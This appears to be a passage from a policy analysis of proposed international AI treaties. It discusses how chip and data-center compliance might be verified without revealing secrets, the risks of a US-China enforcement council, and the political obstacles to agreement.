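Verification could expose trade secrets, personal data and military projects. Baker and colleagues propose that equipment trusted by both sides examine the data and release little more than whether a project complies. Harack (2026) also argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing state or company secrets. These methods work best for declared data centers. A search for undeclared chips depends on informants, interviews and visits to private buildings, which software cannot make much less intrusive. Setting a higher limit would help more because officials would have fewer people to investigate.

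The draft treaty would also concentrate power. The United States and China could veto the technical body's decisions, and the council might be able to disable other countries' chips remotely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but think unrestricted development is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligent system. Only people who expect such systems fairly soon will find that argument persuasive. It also gives other countries no reason to accept a council of two, although the draft allows more members. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would help if those parties included countries without large AI companies.

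Politics may be a greater obstacle than detection. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis but say these might stop an agreement before any technical limit does. Scher and colleagues concede that governments are not ready to sign their treaty. They propose starting with voluntary disclosures between the United States and China, then testing inspections, and adopting binding limits later. A crisis could speed this up, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for nuclear arms control. Meanwhile, companies keep selling chips that inspectors would later have to find. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret government data centers probably did not exist yet, but that governments might start building them as they came to see AI as a source of military power.
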